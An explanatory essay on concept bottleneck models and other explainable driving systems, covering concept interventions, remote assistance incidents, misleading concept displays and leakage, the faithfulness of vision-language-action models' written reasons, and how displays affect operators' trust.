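Concept bottleneck models make their decisions from named concepts alone, so a person can replace a wrong concept and see what the model decides instead. Researchers call this concept intervention. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, write the model's normal answer as

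y = f(g(x))

where g estimates the concepts from the input x, and f computes the answer from those estimates. If a person replaces the estimates with a corrected set, c̃, the model computes a new answer:

ỹ = f(c̃)

In one example, a model fails to detect a bird's striped chest and predicts the wrong species. When the user switches the concept "striped chest" on, the model predicts the correct species.

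The serial version of CW-Net has the same structure, so its developers could in principle let an operator do this. In the parallel version, an edit would change only what the screen shows.

Correcting concepts is harder in driving than in bird photographs because each candidate path has its own concept values. An operator who says "there is a cyclist" has not said which paths go near the cyclist. The table gives an invented example with three paths and two concepts, in which the classifier has missed a cyclist ahead. The scoring layer multiplies "close to cyclist" by −3 and "slow" by −1, adds the results, and picks the path with the highest score.

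| Path | "Close to cyclist" | "Slow" | Original score | Score if the operator sets "close to cyclist" to 1 for every path | Score if the operator sets it to 1 only for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −3.10 | −3.10 |
| Steer wide | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.43 | −3.40 | −0.43 |
| Brake | 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.93 | −3.90 | −0.93 |

The planner originally carries on towards the cyclist. If the operator sets the concept to 1 for every path, all three scores fall by the same amount, so the car still carries on. It steers wide only if the operator corrects the dangerous path alone. CW-Net's real scoring layer might respond to a change in every path at once, but it wouldn't necessarily avoid the cyclist.

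An operator could mark the cyclist on a camera image and let the software work out which paths pass too close. Removing a phantom vehicle is simpler, because no path leads towards it and the operator can set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every path. But a mistake in this correction is more dangerous, because the operator may delete a real vehicle.

### Why a true correction can fail

Even a correct edit to the concepts may not produce a correct decision, because the model's later layers can still give a wrong answer (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023, *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*).

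Motional's cyclist case suggests how this could happen in a car. If a scoring layer learns to copy a planner that has no suitable input for cyclists, it is unlikely to give "close to cyclist" any weight. An operator who correctly raised the reading from 1% to 100% might then see no change in the car's path.

The later layers can also respond wrongly to a true value because they learned from imperfect values. Suppose a classifier gives "close to cyclist" a value of 0.6 when a cyclist is in the lane and 0.4 when a cyclist is on a path right beside it. A scoring layer trained on these values can learn to slow at 0.6 and drive on at 0.4. Both cyclists are close, so an operator might correct both values to 1. This would erase the difference the scoring layer relied on and give it a number it never received in training.

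In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the later layers. Without corrections, a model whose later layers had learned from the true concept values did slightly worse than the others on a task with ten concepts. It did best once the researchers replaced all ten predicted values with the true ones. Supplying the true values slightly increased the error of another model, whose concept classifier and later layers had been trained together with very little weight on the concept labels.

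CW-Net also trains its classifier and scoring layer together, so editing its concepts carries the same risk. But training gives the concept labels as much weight as the choice of path, which should keep the concept values much closer to the meanings of their names than in Koh's worst case.

In a more recent test, edits to a model's concepts both fixed and introduced errors, even though every edit followed the dataset's labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a script to strengthen the concepts listed for each bird photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 61% of the model's wrong answers (about 830) but made 10% of its right ones wrong (about 440). A driver would leave the car alone most of the time and so avoid many of the harmful edits, but would have to recognise when an edit was needed.

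### What people do when they can edit concepts

Bogani and colleagues tested human corrections in two online studies with 705 people. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one study and told apart two species of sparrow in the other. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw the six concepts behind it, and some could switch those concepts on or off and watch the answer change. Each person classified ten items, two of which the model got wrong, and received no feedback.

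| Result | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the model | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with concepts displayed | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never edited a concept | 36% | 35% |

On average, letting people edit the concepts added almost nothing beyond showing them. People mostly edited concepts that were wrong, but they left two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged in the sparrow study and over three-quarters in the email study, partly because a third of participants never edited anything. If those participants saw a typical share of wrong concepts, the others changed about half of the wrong concepts they saw in the sparrow study and a third in the email study.

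Editing concepts may have helped the people who did it, at least with the sparrows. Participants were right in 88% of the trials in which they changed a concept and 79% of those in which they did not. With the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The researchers think that editing works better when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to check. A stripe on a bird's chest is easy to check, but people may disagree about whether an email conveys "time pressure". The researchers acknowledge that the people who chose to edit may have been more engaged, but doubt that this explains the whole benefit.

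Operators can judge some driving concepts more reliably than others. They can usually tell whether there is a cyclist, but they cannot tell by eye whether another vehicle is 2.9 or 3.1 metres away. That difference determines whether CW-Net's eight-concept version should call the vehicle "close". Operators may also be unsure whether a van with its hazard lights on is parked or about to pull out. The switches in Bogani's studies did not let people express doubt about a concept.

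Human error matters more when most readings are already right. Suppose ten of a display's 100 concept readings are wrong. At the rates in the sparrow study, people would correct about three of those ten but wrongly change four or five of the 90 correct ones, leaving slightly more errors than before. The study's participants could recover from a bad edit because they made the final choice themselves. An operator would have much less chance to recover if the car acted directly on the edit.

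Some of the apparent mistakes may have been deliberate tests of the model. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) describes two studies in which people could adjust a model's concepts. In one, lay participants played a version of blackjack with the model's help. When the model was accurate, nearly 75% of their edits changed which concepts were present without correcting an error, apparently to see how the answer would change. In the other, dermatology experts classifying images split their edits almost evenly between correcting errors and exploring the model.

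The blackjack study had only 13 people in each group, and Bogani and colleagues say its sliders may have confused people by offering intermediate values for concepts that were either true or false. The distinction between a question and an instruction still matters for a car. Asking "what would you do if that vehicle were not there?" is useful when the answer appears on a screen but dangerous when the car acts on it. An engineer can safely ask such questions in a replay, but a driver's controls would need to keep questions separate from instructions.

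### When the vehicle asks the question

Remote assistance is the closest equivalent to concept intervention in vehicles that carry the public. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help automated vehicles, and his office (2026) published their answers with a report in March.

Waymo's letter to Markey says that its assistants respond to requests from vehicles rather than watching them continuously. The vehicle sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an assistant supplies a fact or some advice. The assistants' tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and the vehicle usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. It can also reject the advice. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about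 to enter it.

A yes-or-no question of this kind resembles a concept intervention, since the software identifies something uncertain, a person supplies the value, and the software selects the action. The person also doesn't have to search a list for errors, which participants in Bogani's studies often failed to do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to tests of concept bottleneck models, by limiting the number of corrections and choosing the concepts most likely to change the answer.

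But the vehicle has to detect that it needs help. A planner that detects, with high confidence, a vehicle that isn't there may not send a request. Waymo's assistants do not watch unprompted for mistakes, and could hardly do so with about 70 of them on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles. Operators in the car are better placed to notice a confident error, but so far they have no way to answer a question about it.

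Motional's assistants correct the car's planned path. The company's letter describes a car that stops at unusual traffic controls in a pickup area and sends the assistant some context and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it judges it safe. Suggesting a path avoids having to translate "there is a cyclist" into values for 146 candidates, but it corrects only the present choice, so the planner may misread the next similar scene in the same way.

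According to Tesla's letter, its staff can do more. They can advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards or, as a last resort, drive it directly. They may take control only at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Direct control could move a car whose planner keeps it stopped, because it doesn't require the planner to interpret a correction. But it relies on the data link and the camera view. At 10 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres for each second of delay between a command and the car's response, and Tesla's letter doesn't state how long that delay is.

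Waymo says it does not use remote driving. It has built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A vehicle that can reject an operator's advice can still act on a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

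On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a street in Austin, Texas. Students were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, without hitting anyone.

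The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but its preliminary account establishes that the car had correctly stopped and set off again after a person gave it false information.

Waymo says in its letter that its vehicles are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. That safeguard works best when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist entering the suggested route. A car that asks whether the signals are active may have little evidence to contradict the answer. The NTSB does not say how confident the software was, or why the assistant answered "No". Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied, which may have made the scene more misleading.

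Showing the assistant a concept reading beside the video, such as "stop arm extended" at 70%, might have helped here, but a reading of 20% could have made the wrong answer more likely. A more dependable safeguard would be for Waymo to require a second assistant to confirm a "no", because the wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. Both assistants could still make the same mistake if the camera view were poor.

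Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often such errors occur. Markey asked for the number of remote sessions that changed a vehicle's plan and for details of any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo called this information confidential, and Tesla also withheld its figures. Motional said its remote staff had not contributed to any crash or near-miss. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in remarks reported by Futurism that companies don't disclose how often they use remote assistance because it would reveal how limited their systems are.

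### Making a correction last

An operator's correction normally lasts only for that drive, so the car may make the same mistake the next day. Steinmann and colleagues propose a memory that stores a model's known errors and the human corrections. When a new input resembles a stored error, the memory can flag it or apply the old correction automatically. If a car with this memory detected a vehicle that wasn't there, it might need only one correction for that spot. But it would also repeat a wrong correction, and it might ignore a real vehicle that later stopped in the same place.

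Companies can also use corrections as training data. Motional says in its letter that it can train on paths its remote staff have reviewed, so that vehicles need less help in future. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. Motional credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how much the number of requests fell. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from training on reviewed paths.

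Concept readings can help engineers with an earlier step, finding scenes to learn from. After the cone test, for example, they could search recorded drives for moments when "approaching stopped vehicle" was high but the perception system had detected no vehicle. Tomov does not say what the team changed to resolve the fault, or how the car drove afterwards.

The search would not show them how to make the repair. If they only corrected the labels and retrained CW-Net, the scoring layer would still learn to copy the original planner, including its phantom stops. They would also have to repair that planner or give the scoring layer better choices to copy. If the frozen encoder represented a concrete barrier and a stopped van with nearly the same numbers, they might have to retrain the encoder too. The cyclist fault called for a different repair, because relabelling would not supply the input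 that the planner lacked.

The engineers would then need to drive the car past real stopped vehicles as well as the spot where it had stopped for a phantom one. If the planner no longer reacts to phantom vehicles, it may have learned to tell them from real ones, or it may have become less likely to react to either.

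## How can a concept display mislead?

An engineer repairing a planner and a driver deciding whether to take over may both start from the same displayed number. Kenny told MIT News that explanations in high-stakes settings such as driving should not be "potentially misleading", and he relied on CW-Net's causal faithfulness to prevent this. But faithfulness concerns only how the readings influence the choice of path. A faithful reading can still be wrong about the road, and its label may not describe all the information in the number.

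### A vehicle that isn't there

Kenny and colleagues tested their concepts on scenes they had kept out of training. The classifier for "approaching stopped vehicle" detected 89% of real cases (its recall), but only 20% of its detections were correct (its precision).

The number of false readings a driver would see depends on how common stopped vehicles are. In the table, one scene in 100 has a stopped vehicle ahead, a rate chosen only for illustration.

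| 10,000 scenes | Concept detected | Concept not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead (100) | 89 | 11 |
| No stopped vehicle ahead (9,900) | 356 | 9,544 |

In this example, a detection raises the chance of a stopped vehicle from 1% to 20%, so the vehicle is still probably not there. If the concept is not detected, the chance falls to about one in 870, which leaves the driver in much less doubt about the road than a detection does. A driver who assumed every detection was false and accelerated would be right four times in five, but would otherwise be accelerating toward a stopped vehicle.

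The percentages on the screen make it harder to see how often detections are wrong. Most people would take "approaching stopped vehicle 80%" to mean that there is a vehicle in eight cases out of ten. In the held-out data, only 20% of detections of stopped vehicles were correct. If a detection means any reading above 50%, those readings on average greatly overstated the chance of a vehicle.

The low precision also weakens the diagnosis in the traffic-cone case, where the team concluded that the planner was reacting to a phantom vehicle. In the table, the concept gives a false detection in 3.6% of scenes without a stopped vehicle, so one could appear on the screen during a stop that had another cause. That coincidence is unlikely at a single stop, but repeated stops at the same spot add little evidence, because the network receives nearly the same input each time and will tend to produce the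 same error. If 5% of scenes had a stopped vehicle ahead instead of 1%, the false detection rate would be about 19%, and a coincidence would be quite likely.

When the displayed concepts control the car, even a false detection shows the driver something the planner used. But if the original planner drives and the concepts are only displayed alongside it, the classifier may be the only part of the software that made the mistake. The driver would then be waiting for a stop that the car isn't going to make.

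MIT News says that the large training set enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% precision reported in the 2024 preprint. The team may have improved the classifier since then, but The Rundown AI reports that the supplementary results of the *Nature* paper also show errors in concept classification.

### What a low cyclist reading could tell the driver

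The "close to cyclist" concept scored near zero for accuracy in the preprint, so its reading would usually be low whether or not a cyclist was there. The reading below 1% that made Motional's safety driver more cautious therefore carried almost no information about that cyclist.

The later analysis suggests that the classifier failed because it had no cyclist input, so the "1%" score may still have carried information about the planner. But too few cyclists in the training data could have produced the same score, and a driver who sees "1%" cannot tell which was the cause.

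Before the drive, an engineer with the accuracy results could have warned the driver that the display could not recognise cyclists and not to assume that the planner could. That warning would have covered every cyclist on the route, without the driver having to read a display while approaching one. The live reading only added a reminder. In a car whose planner could pass cyclists safely, a permanently low reading could also have done harm, because the driver might have taken over unnecessarily.

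### The braking case that Kenny and colleagues left out

CW-Net calculates concepts only after the path generator has proposed its candidate paths. If all of those paths end within ten metres, the car will stop whatever the concept readings are, and it will stop again if an engineer replays the scene with any reading set to zero. The screen will still display some concept at a high percentage, and someone looking for a reason for the stop will probably mistake that concept for the cause.

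In a fourth real braking case, which Kenny and colleagues left out of their reported results, the path generator was at fault. The concept on the display had not caused the braking, but the answers of people who read the explanation still shifted significantly.

The omitted case matters for interpreting the three reported ones. In those three, a reader who understood the explanation and one who would accept any cause it gave would both give up the driver's mistaken belief, so their ratings would look the same. Their ratings would differ only when the explanation was wrong, because a reader who could judge it would have some reason not to accept it. The omitted case is the only one of the four in which the explanation was known to name the wrong cause, and people's answers changed in that case too.

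The rating scale made the problem worse because it measured only how much participants agreed with the driver's belief, not what they believed instead. A participant could correctly reject that belief, adopt the displayed concept as the cause, and be just as wrong as before. Asking participants to choose among several causes, or to predict whether the car would stop again after a specific change to the scene, would have revealed this mistake.

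Kenny and colleagues reply that the explanation led them to the fault in the path generator. This is a good argument for using the display as an engineering tool, since even a misleading reading can help an investigator find the right part of the software. But they could inspect the path generator, which neither the study's participants, who had only the video and text, nor a driver watching the road and the screen can do.

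Leaving the case out is defensible if the aim is to learn whether correct explanations help. The reported effect then applies to explanations that experts have already checked, but an operator would see correct and incorrect ones in the same format. One case is also too few to show how often people accept a wrong concept, and a statistically significant shift may be small.

### What else a percentage can carry

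A concept's value can contain information that its name does not describe. This is called leakage, and it can mislead an operator even when the label is correct. Suppose a car meets a cyclist in ten scenes, five on bends and five on straight roads. Its classifier recognises the cyclist every time, but its reading happens to be 80% on bends and 90% on straight roads. During training, the scoring layer learns to slow down at 80% and keep going at 90%.

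An operator who watches the car slow on a bend with "close to cyclist" at 80% will conclude that it slowed for the cyclist. On the next straight road the reading is even higher, so the operator expects the car to slow again, but it doesn't, because it had been slowing for bends. Every reading was right about the cyclist, and all the information passed through the concept, so checks of accuracy and of causal faithfulness would both have failed to detect the problem.

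*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to soft concept labels, which are probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.9. Hard labels allow only yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses this difference to measure leakage:

I_leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the model's target, such as whether to slow down, c is the hard label, and ĉ is the soft label. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. In the example, someone who knows only that there is a cyclist can predict whether the car will slow no better than by tossing a coin, so the first term is one bit. Someone who also knows the exact percentage can predict it every time, so the second term is zero. The leakage is therefore one bit, which is all the information needed to predict whether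 the car will slow.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's value reveals more about the right answer than the concept itself does, as with the bend. In inter-concept leakage, the value reveals more about another concept than the true labels would. Cars often move slowly at intersections, so some overlap between "slow" and "intersection" is expected. Leakage occurs when the value for "slow" contains more information about whether the car is at an intersection than this overlap explains.

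One argument for leakage is that a short list of concepts cannot describe everything a good driver needs to know. Hard labels would make CW-Net's explanations cleaner, but they would give many of its candidate paths the same score and probably make the driving worse.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. It adds that models with a richer representation of each concept can be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks, because they tend to leak more. This is a concern for CCW-Net, the proposed successor to CW-Net, because it can use 16 numbers per concept.

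Unfamiliar scenes can also cause what *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) calls leakage poisoning. Information that bypasses the concepts may be reliable on inputs like those in training but become meaningless on others. Human corrections can then fail, because the corrupted information still affects the answer after the person fixes the concept. The paper's example is a noisy X-ray that an expert can still read. In driving, an operator might be able to see a cyclist in heavy snow and correct the concept, but the scoring layer might still respond to the snow's effect on the information that bypasses the concepts.

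Engineers could look for leakage by replaying recorded drives with every concept rounded to yes or no. The exact percentages must have mattered wherever the car's choice changed. Rounding would also create ties, so the replay would flag some harmless changes, but it would show engineers which moments to examine.

### A reason that isn't on the list

The eight-concept version has no concept for pedestrians, so it can't show that the car slowed because of one. If the planner slowed the car for a pedestrian standing at the kerb near an intersection, the screen might show "slow" and "intersection", and the driver would reasonably assume that the car had slowed for the intersection. The driver might then expect the car to keep its speed past a pedestrian on a road with no intersection.

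When a concept is missing, the car may depend on leakage to drive well. The better the wrapped car handles pedestrians without a concept for them, the more information its readings must carry beyond what their labels describe. If the readings carry no information about a pedestrian, they match their labels more closely, but the car may not slow down.

MIT News says the researchers could extend CW-Net to cover more concepts. Each addition needs labelled scenes, and the classifier may still fail to recognise a listed concept, as its near-zero score for "close to cyclist" shows. No list will include obstacles that nobody thought of, and those are the most likely to surprise an operator.

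Software could warn operators when the concept list is inadequate by running the original scoring layer and CW-Net's replacement on the same paths and comparing their choices. If the original stops the car and the replacement would drive on, the original may have used something that the concepts did not convey. A message such as "displayed concepts do not explain this stop" would be more useful than the highest percentage. Agreement between the two layers would be less informative, because leakage could let the replacement copy the original even when no displayed concept accounts for the choice.

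### Written reasons and the paths that go with them

A sentence could name the pedestrian at the kerb without anyone having put "pedestrian" on a list. This is one attraction of vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images into both text and a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process in two steps. The model receives a context x, made up of camera frames, the car's recent motion and text such as driving instructions. From this it generates written reasons c, and then a path a:

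c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

The symbol "~" means that the model draws its output from possibilities with different probabilities. The x in the second line means that the path depends directly on the images and the car's motion as well as on the text, so the model can learn to plan from those and make little use of the text. CW-Net's serial version removes this direct dependence by giving its scoring layer only the concepts.

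Models differ in how they connect the text they write to the path they plan. AutoVLA generates its reasons and then its path as one sequence. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write a single sentence of cause and effect, and a separate component then produces the path. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives an internal summary instead of the text of those answers.

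Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text affected the path by editing it while leaving the images alone. In one edit, another language model rewrote the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. In others, they deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless characters, or substituted a decision from another scene. They measured how far each edit moved the path and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

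A separate test used unedited outputs whose text specified that the car would go left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. The table gives results from 349 real driving events. The percentages in the middle columns are calculated from the study's average path changes.

| Model | Effect of deleting the reasons (cameras blanked = 100%) | Effect of rewriting the decision (cameras blanked = 100%) | Path ended on the stated side |
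|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's text usually matched the direction of its path, but rewriting the decision in the text had much less effect than removing the text. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left, without the sentence influencing the path. An operator could then use the text to predict the turn but would be wrong to treat the text as the reason for the turn.

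Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite combination. Its path responded more than the other models' paths to a rewritten decision, but its unedited statements of direction were no more accurate than chance. The scoring may partly explain this, because the researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended, and a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. But the paths that went with "left" and "right" ended only one centimetre apart at the median, so the words barely helped predict the side.

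*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence. It inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or a record of the car's motion. The text had no measurable influence in Alpamayo-1.5, and only a small one in another model, OpenREAD, once the images were removed. The two studies therefore disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's reasons have a modest effect or none, but even the modest effect was only about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras.

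When Manalu and colleagues digitally erased an object that a model had cited, the new text never described it as still present, so the text does respond at least partly to the road scene. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, its text called for nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. An operator who read both explanations would have expected two different manoeuvres.

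Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, looked for cases where a model's text did not match its driving. Their model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre such as yielding or changing lanes, and then produces a path. They used Google's Gemini model to judge whether these steps agreed with each other, after checking that its judgments matched those of a majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases.

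When the initial version of the model was tested on about 20,000 scenes recorded in Germany, the named manoeuvre agreed with the justification 95% of the time. But the scene description matched the camera view in only 48% of cases, and the path matched the justification in 43%. Every link from the camera view to the path held in 28%. An operator who judged the explanation by whether its statements agreed with each other would therefore be misled, because they did so far more often than they matched the road or the car's movement.

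Training can reduce these inconsistencies. Foutter and colleagues built a second model, Pinocchio, to detect them, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. All the links then held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths, but the average path error rose by about 4%. They acknowledge that consistency does not prove faithfulness, because a model could still choose its path in some other way and produce text that happens to agree with it.

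The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, the version trained only for accurate paths produced text that called for slowing down, but its path sped up. Alpamayo-1.5's text said the vehicle would yield to the cyclist, but its path steered without braking. The Pinocchio-trained model produced a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, which may account for some of the failures.

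A car could check for such contradictions as it drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares a model's text with its path. The comparison is hard because the text describes movement relative to the scene ("pass the truck on the left"), while the path is a list of coordinates. A warning that the two disagree would help an operator who is about to rely on a displayed statement that the car will yield. If they agree, the operator can be more confident about what the car will do next, but not about why it will do it.

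### Wrong reasons and empty ones

People can respond to an explanation even when it gives them no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people waiting at a photocopier to let someone go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when given a real reason, and 93% agreed when the reason was only that the person had "to make copies". With 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect. 24% agreed with or without it, compared with 42% when given the real reason.

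People can show the same habit with software. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues found that people trusted an intelligent system about as much when its explanations contained no information as when they were real. Neither experiment involved driving, but a routine stop resembles the five-page request, since checking the reason takes effort and little seems to depend on it. A driver might accept "Stopping for traffic" at dozens of such stops. The photocopier result suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, but a driver may not know that a stop matters until it is too late to check.

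The generic sentence in CW-Net's 120-person study was also an empty explanation. The study had no group that saw only the video, so we cannot tell whether the sentence itself had an effect. If it made the driver's mistaken belief seem more acceptable, part of the difference between the groups came from that sentence and not from the concepts.

Wrong explanations can also make people trust a car less. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car's explanations were sometimes wrong. The errors lowered participants' comfort in relying on the car, their confidence in its ability and their satisfaction with the explanations. They also lowered ratings of how well the car drove, although the driving was identical. More serious errors, and errors in situations with more potential for harm, had larger effects.

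This seems to contradict the fourth braking case, where a wrong explanation persuaded people. The difference may be how easily they could detect the mistake. People can check "stopping for a pedestrian" against the street outside, but they can't see a path generator. If that is right, operators will notice when an explanation is wrong about the road but accept many that are wrong about the software.

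Passengers had some reason to give the lower driving ratings that Kaufman and Kirsh call surprising, because a car that misidentifies what it is responding to may drive well on this trip and badly on the next. With a concept display, a lower rating is fair if the planner uses the false "approaching stopped vehicle" to choose a path. If the label comes from a classifier that the planner never uses, the operator is blaming the planner for a fault in the display.

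## Does a display bring trust into line with reliability?

When a driver trusts a car less after a wrong explanation, their trust may become more or less accurate, depending on how well the car drives. Wischnewski et al. (2023) note in their survey of the field that calibration depends on both how trustworthy the car is and how trustworthy it seems. Researchers therefore have to measure the car's reliability as well as the driver's trust. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is an improvement only if people trusted the car too little before.

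### Twenty failures in 100 situations

Suppose operators supervise a car through 100 situations. Its planner makes a dangerous mistake in 20 of them and drives soundly in the other 80. Without a display, the operators intervene in 10 of the mistakes and 8 of the sound situations. With a display that alarms them, they intervene in 16 of the mistakes and 40 of the sound situations. The table adds two other displays, also with invented numbers.

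| Display | Interventions in 20 failures | Interventions in 80 sound situations | Situations left to the car | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 82 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Alarming | 16 | 40 | 44 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Reassuring | 5 | 4 | 91 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Informative | 16 | 8 | 76 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

The hit rate is the share of failures in which operators intervene, and the false-alarm rate is the share of situations the car handles correctly in which they intervene. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 1 for an operator who intervenes in every failure and never otherwise, and 0 for one whose interventions are unrelated to whether the car is failing.

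With the alarming display, operators catch six more failures than they do without a display, but they are worse at telling failures from sound driving. With the reassuring display, they leave 91 situations to the car and miss 15 of the 20 failures. These operators are likely to say that they trust the car, so the reassuring display would probably score highest in a survey of trust. The informative display is the only one that improves operators' decisions, yet their average trust might barely change, because they leave the car alone almost as often as they do without a display.

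Even when average trust matches average reliability exactly, operators may rely on the car in the wrong situations. Operators without a display rely on the car in 82 situations, and it drives soundly in 80, yet they miss half the failures. In Lee and See's terms, the overall level of their trust is about right, but its specificity is poor.

The alarming display also makes operators readier to intervene, and a change in readiness can alter the difference between the two rates on its own. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates readiness from the ability to tell the cases apart. It measures that ability as

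d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Without a display, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. With the alarming display it is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. If operators had kept their original ability and merely become readier to intervene, they could have caught 16 failures at the cost of about 26 needless interventions. They made 40.

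The alarming display could still be the safer choice if failures were this common. With it, operators make 32 more needless interventions and catch six more failures, or about five needless interventions for each extra failure caught. That may be acceptable if the failures are collisions and the interventions are light touches on the brake. But if the car failed in one situation in 1,000 and the rates stayed the same, operators would make about 1,300 more needless interventions for each extra failure caught.

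### What questionnaires and takeovers measure

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, asked people how strongly they agreed with "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". These questions are quick to answer, and researchers can repeat them during a drive. But the answers partly reflect attitudes people had before they saw the car.

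Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, showed 206 people pictures of two scenarios in an automated car. In one, another car merges dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the participant's car slows to 20 km/h on an apparently empty street, and then a school appears from behind trees. At each stage, participants chose what they would do, from letting the car continue to taking over, and answered questions about trust.

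People who trusted the car more in one scenario tended to trust it more in the other (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), but how much control they gave it in one scenario was unrelated to how much they gave it in the other (−0.002). Trust scores were about as closely related to participants' earlier negative attitudes towards automated cars (−0.58) as to how much control they gave the car (0.58). A good operator has to adjust their reliance to the scene, and trust scores reflected much less of that adjustment than the choices did. The analysis is preliminary, and the choices were hypothetical.

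Behaviour is a better measure of reliance, but people also take over for reasons unrelated to trust. One of Tanevska's participants felt safe but still preferred to handle the situation personally. Another took control because 20 km/h felt too slow. A driver who does not take over may trust the car or may not be paying attention.

Some researchers record both what people report and how they behave. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Investigation of Drivers’ Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, in which 42 people watched 30 videos of takeover situations as the system's performance varied. An experiment needs this variation because researchers can't calculate a hit rate if the car never fails, or a false-alarm rate if it always fails.

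### When the car shows how sure it is

Researchers have tested calibration most directly with displays of the car's uncertainty. In a 2013 experiment, Tove Helldin and colleagues gave some drivers in a simulator a row of seven bars that showed how well the car could currently drive itself. Those drivers trusted the automation less, took over faster, and could spend longer on other tasks than drivers without the bars.

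Beller and colleagues tested a simpler display, a face-like symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. They varied whether drivers had the symbol and how reliable the automation was while drivers did other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had more time left before a collision. These drivers also understood better that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more than drivers without the symbol did.

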